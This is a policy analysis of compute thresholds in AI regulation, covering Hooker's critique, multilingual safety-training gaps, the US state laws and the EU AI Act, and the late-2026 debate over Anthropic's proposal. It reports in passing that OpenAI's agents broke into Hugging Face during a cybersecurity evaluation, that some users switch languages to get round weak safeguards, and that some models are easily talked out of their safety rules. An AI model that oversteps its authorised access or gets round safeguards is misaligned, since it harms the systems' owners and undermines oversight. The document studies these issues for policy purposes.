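Hooker objects that a FLOP count ignores safety training, but the Commission ignores it on purpose when it classifies models. A developer can't get a model out of the systemic-risk category by citing its safety measures, although those measures can help the developer meet the category's duties. That seems reasonable, since somebody has to check whether the safety training works, but it also means that making a model safer doesn't change how it is classified.

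Safety training can also work in one language and fail in another, and this language gap is the interview's other subject. Cohere Labs' *The AI Language Gap* (2024) notes that leading models cover only a small share of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. It describes this as unfair to speakers of the other languages and dangerous for everyone, because malicious users can switch to a language in which a model's safeguards are weak. It recommends that governments fund multilingual research and datasets, and treat multilingual work as part of making any model safe.

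Hooker and her colleagues tested how well safety training works across languages in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024). They paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino, to write 7,419 prompts that might draw harmful answers from a model. The writers marked each prompt as "global" if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or "local" if recognising it takes cultural knowledge. In one local prompt, the writer asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not be educated.

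The researchers trained a version of Aya 23 with 8 billion parameters, using six of the languages. They had a larger model rephrase some of the prompts, collected two answers to each prompt, and asked GPT-4 which was better. About 15% of the training examples concerned safety and the rest were general. They first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

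On a common set of prompts translated into all six languages, harmful answers fell by 54.7%. The model also became more useful, and GPT-4 rated its answers above the original model's on 71% of ordinary requests. On the prompts that native speakers wrote, harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French, where local harms increased.

GPT-4 also judged which answers were harmful, and it flagged fewer than people did. In a sample checked by native speakers, GPT-4 rated 30.8% of the original model's answers as harmful, and the native speakers rated 56.7% as harmful. After training, GPT-4's figure was 14.4% and the native speakers' was 30.5%. By the human count, harmful answers still fell by about 46%, a large improvement.

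All this took very little compute. Even if each of the roughly 35,000 training examples had been 1,000 tokens long, one pass through them would have taken about 1.7 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the European threshold. Neither a change that roughly halved a model's harmful answers nor the difference between Arabic and French would show up in its reported FLOP.

The problem has persisted beyond the models of 2024. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that safety training is rare outside English and that most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such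 as Hausa and Igbo, though that figure may come from older models. The causes are less clear. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which analyses 1.9 million responses in ten languages, finds that the degradation is only weakly linked to mistranslation and concludes that several causes interact.

Hooker also argues that compute thresholds may penalise multilingual models, which serve more people. A model of fixed size has to divide its capacity among its languages, so it does worse in each than a model trained on that language alone. Developers compensate by using more compute for each language they add, so a harmless multilingual model could cross the threshold before an equally capable English one. The argument suits Cohere, which builds multilingual models. In 2024 it also applied mostly to future models, since the larger Aya 23, with 35 billion parameters, would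 have needed about 48 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations.

### A threshold that moves

Hooker thinks fixed limits work for quantities that stay much the same from year to year, such as babies' birth weights. But a few AI models use vastly more compute than the rest, and the whole distribution keeps shifting. She would therefore replace the fixed threshold with a relative one and examine the top 5 to 10% of each year's models.

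A regulator with a small staff could plan better for ten models a year than for a number that keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. The regulator would also gain experience with models already in use.

She would also stop ranking models by compute alone and combine several measures into a risk index. If a government feared biological weapons, for instance, the index would include tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a companion paper for policymakers, suggests adding where a model is used and how many people it may affect. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter but also calls for research on combining it with capability tests or user numbers.

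Neither Hooker nor Cohere says how to weight the measures, and the weights can change which models a regulator examines first. Suppose an index averages three percentile ranks, for compute, biology and hacking. Model X ranks at 99, 60 and 60, for an average of 73. Model Y ranks at 50, 95 and 95, for an average of 80, so the regulator would examine Y first. If compute counted double, X would score 79.5 and Y 72.5, so the regulator would start with X. The regulator would also have to test all 200 models, or trust their developers' results, to find the ten it wanted to examine, while counting FLOPs takes almost no work by comparison.

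A more serious problem is that the rule selects ten models however safe or dangerous the year's models are. If only three of the 200 could give real help with a biological weapon, at least seven others would go through the extra checks unnecessarily. If 30 could, at least 20 of them would not get the extra checks. One of Hooker's examples of a moving threshold, the EU's measure of poverty risk, avoids this problem. It counts people as at risk if their income is below 60% of the median, a line that rises with incomes but doesn't fix how many people fall below it. A similar rule for AI might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the year's largest.

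Developers would also lose the ability to plan. With a fixed compute threshold, a company can work out before a training run whether its model will cross the threshold. Under Hooker's rule, the company wouldn't yet know its own test scores or its rivals'. A regulator could publish last year's tenth-best score as this year's threshold, but then more than ten models might pass it, and the regulator could no longer predict its workload.

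Hooker would rank models within classes, such as general-purpose and biological ones, to keep the comparison fair. If there were 160 general-purpose models and 40 biological ones, the top 5% of each would be eight and two models. This would stop large language models from filling the whole top 5%, but a developer could choose its training data to get into the more convenient class, just as it could under the American order, which uses the word "primarily".

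Her remaining proposals are easier to adopt. She wants standard rules for reporting FLOP, which the Commission has largely supplied for Europe, and she wants governments to state publicly which risks a threshold is meant to reduce. The American order listed dangers for companies to test for but didn't connect any of them to its threshold.

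## How defenders replied and what lawmakers did, 2024 to 2026

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defence of such thresholds, governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause. They still want governments to use it, because a regulator has to decide which models to examine before anyone has examined them, and they think no other measure works as well for that decision.

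### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds give mostly practical reasons. Training compute tracks a model's ability at least roughly, and a developer can estimate it before a run and calculate it easily afterwards. Large runs are expensive, so a high threshold mainly affects rich companies. A developer who avoids the rule by using less compute with the same methods ends up with a weaker and usually safer model.

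Outsiders can also check how much computing a training run used. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at peak speed. A run of 10^25 operations would therefore keep about 53,000 of these chips busy for a week, and a cloud company would know if it had rented out that many. The company could confirm the amount of computing to a regulator without revealing how the model works.

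Metrics that track risk more closely than compute are available later or cost more. Nobody can test a model's skill at hacking before the model exists, or count its users before its release. Heim and Koessler would therefore start with compute and let later tests decide what a developer must do. They accept precautions for every model above the compute threshold, as long as officials can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

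The lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also want a threshold to act as a filter, with a way to update it. They accept that better algorithms will bring dangerous abilities to smaller models over time. But they argue that if responsible developers find those abilities first in very large models, society gets some time to prepare defences. They also suggest that a judge could treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm.

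Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* counters the critics by arguing that a government that drops the threshold and measures danger directly would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which large companies can afford and many startups can't. The article proposes setting the threshold above the compute used for GPT-4 and below that expected for GPT-5, testing every model above it, and raising it if the tests find nothing dangerous.

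This answers one group of Hooker's objections well. For example, her complaint that a FLOP count ignores safety training matters much less if the count only decides which models get tested, since the tests can detect the effects of that training. Heim and Koessler say that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the rules that use them. Their criticism has merit for the American order, which mostly required companies to report, but less for the European Act, which also obliges developers above the threshold to reduce risks and protect their models from theft.

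### What a filter misses

False alarms are acceptable in a filter because the tests that follow will correct them. But models that the filter lets through never undergo those tests, and Hooker's criticism is strongest on this point. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could be a significant risk and leave them partly to other laws. Transformer relies on an observation that was reasonable in October 2024, that the leading language models had always been those trained with the most compute. For reasoning models such as o1, the article suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering. It also mentions a clause from versions of a Californian bill that covered any model as capable as those above the compute threshold, and calls this clause "a bit of a fudge".

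The defenders don't justify the choice of number either. Heim and Koessler write that it is highly uncertain how much risk comes with any given amount of compute. They are also unsure whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, while evidence that the covered models are harmless, or a growing burden on small developers, is a reason to raise it. Transformer's proposal does give a reason for setting the line just above the models of the day, though that reason fits 10^26 in 2023 better than 10^25.

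Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. This advice is now outdated because developers have since moved a great deal of compute into reinforcement learning, which contributes much of what makes a model capable.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan made a separate case against model thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argued that the law should apply to companies instead of models, perhaps based on a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. They reasoned that much of the risk depends on how a company runs its security and uses its own models internally, and that a rule for companies wouldn't need a new number each time training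 methods changed. A Michigan bill took a similar approach. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

### From the veto to the state laws

California's legislature passed the first American bill built on a compute threshold, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations could count as a new covered model. Unlike the federal order, the bill would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

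Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, using arguments similar to Hooker's. He wrote that the debate was about whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that the public might feel safer than it was. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, an objection to the bill's whole design that would apply whatever compute threshold it set.

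President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted less than fifteen months, and the Commerce Department had never used its power to replace the interim thresholds with its own definitions.

Newsom signed California's SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report when releasing it. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a safety framework. The law mainly requires disclosure, which may be why Newsom accepted a threshold he had criticised in a stricter bill.

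In 2025, a California State Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. A later Assembly analysis lists other concessions, including the removal of independent audits that were to start in 2030. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation.

Hooker's word "hard-coded" fits SB 53 better than it fit the rules she wrote about. Starting in 2027, a state agency must report every year on whether the definitions need changing, but only the legislature can change them.

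New York's RAISE Act had a wider reach in its June 2025 version, which combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, which directly addressed one of the loopholes Hooker identified. The governor then adopted most of California's provisions to create a common standard, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), and the main tests became California's 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

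Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 315 also requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, a kind of requirement California had dropped.

The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above these laws' threshold of 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models were below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or to talk out of their safety rules than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those tests found weak safeguards, which a compute threshold can't detect wherever it is set.

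Pressure to go further came after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November Newsom's government published recommendations for the next version (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*), including emergency shutdown orders and independent testing throughout a model's development. The recommendations would also have the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, those standards would have no size filter and would bring back the burden on startups that Transformer warned about.

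### Europe keeps its number

The European threshold is still 10^25. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and banned "nudification" apps, but it did not change the threshold. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but has not done so yet.

The practical argument for raising the European threshold is that a growing number of models exceed it. Hooker expected it to cover a handful of models in 2024. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30, and 165 are forecast by the end of 2028, which would give the Commission's staff far more to supervise. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would sharply reduce the number of models covered and match the threshold in the American states.

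However, Epoch AI's count is partly guesswork because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. The case for moving the threshold to 10^26 also assumes that models between the old and new thresholds have fallen well behind the best ones. In December 2026, Anthropic gave evidence that some of them haven't.

### The dispute of late 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed using the European threshold of 10^25 training operations in the United States. Its Advanced AI Framework would cover only developers that train models above this threshold and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and that a test of capabilities might eventually make more sense.

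| Rule or proposal | Compute test | Money test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | none | revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | none | in force |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 | training cost over $100 million | vetoed |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | revenue over $500 million, for the fullest duties | in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | revenue over $500 million | in force from January 2027 |
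| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research spending over $1 billion | proposed |

By October Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill. Politico published the draft, and a company spokesperson confirmed that it represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

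Safety advocates criticized the draft's high bar for blocking a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

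David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, suggested that the threshold was too low. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part, he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

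Sacks is right that a company no longer has to be a giant to train a model with 10^25 operations. On the chip in the Commission's worked example, running at half its peak speed, that takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $11 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. But the framework would still exempt the startup until it met one of the financial criteria. Sacks's argument therefore depends mostly on the word "eventually". More companies will earn $500 million from AI as the industry grows, though a company of that size can probably afford to test its models.

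Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, undercut the other half of the objection on 4 December when he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI. According to the Chinese report 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes training after pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so Anthropic didn't get under the threshold by leaving out reinforcement learning.

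For those models, the gap between the frontier and the proposed threshold is less than tenfold, whereas Sacks had based his argument on a hundredfold gap. He could still be right about other companies. "Most" also allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26. Nesov had earlier guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series and now thinks several of those models were below 10^26. His revision weakens Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can verify compute. A cloud company with the records may be able to verify it, but the public has been guessing, and McCandlish says those guesses have generally been too high.

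A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore exclude most of a leading developer's models from 2026, but it could still cover the developer. Under SB 53, a company with enough revenue has to publish a safety framework if even one of its models is above the threshold. But California requires release reports and much of its incident reporting only for models above 10^26, so a capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can escape both. McCandlish said that reliance on this threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

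Hooker had warned that capable models would fall below a fixed compute threshold, and these did so within two and a half years. They came from one of the richest AI companies, while most of her examples were small open models. A financial test would easily cover such a company, which favours Ball's approach or a combination of the two, but it would do little about a small developer that reached the same efficiency.

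Anthropic has responded by calling for a lower threshold of 10^25. It had supported 10^26 in SB 53 as a starting point. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. The lower threshold may also soon become outdated. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate has continued, matching a 10^26 run of October 2023 took only about 4 × 10^24 in December 2026. That is already below 10^25, though the estimate is very uncertain and the rate may have changed.

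Some researchers at the companies are now looking for a different measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, the text-prediction error that scaling laws describe. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss even without extra compute, so a limit on loss would close the gap that McCandlish described. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss gains from reinforcement learning, the same problem that Hooker found with FLOP counts.
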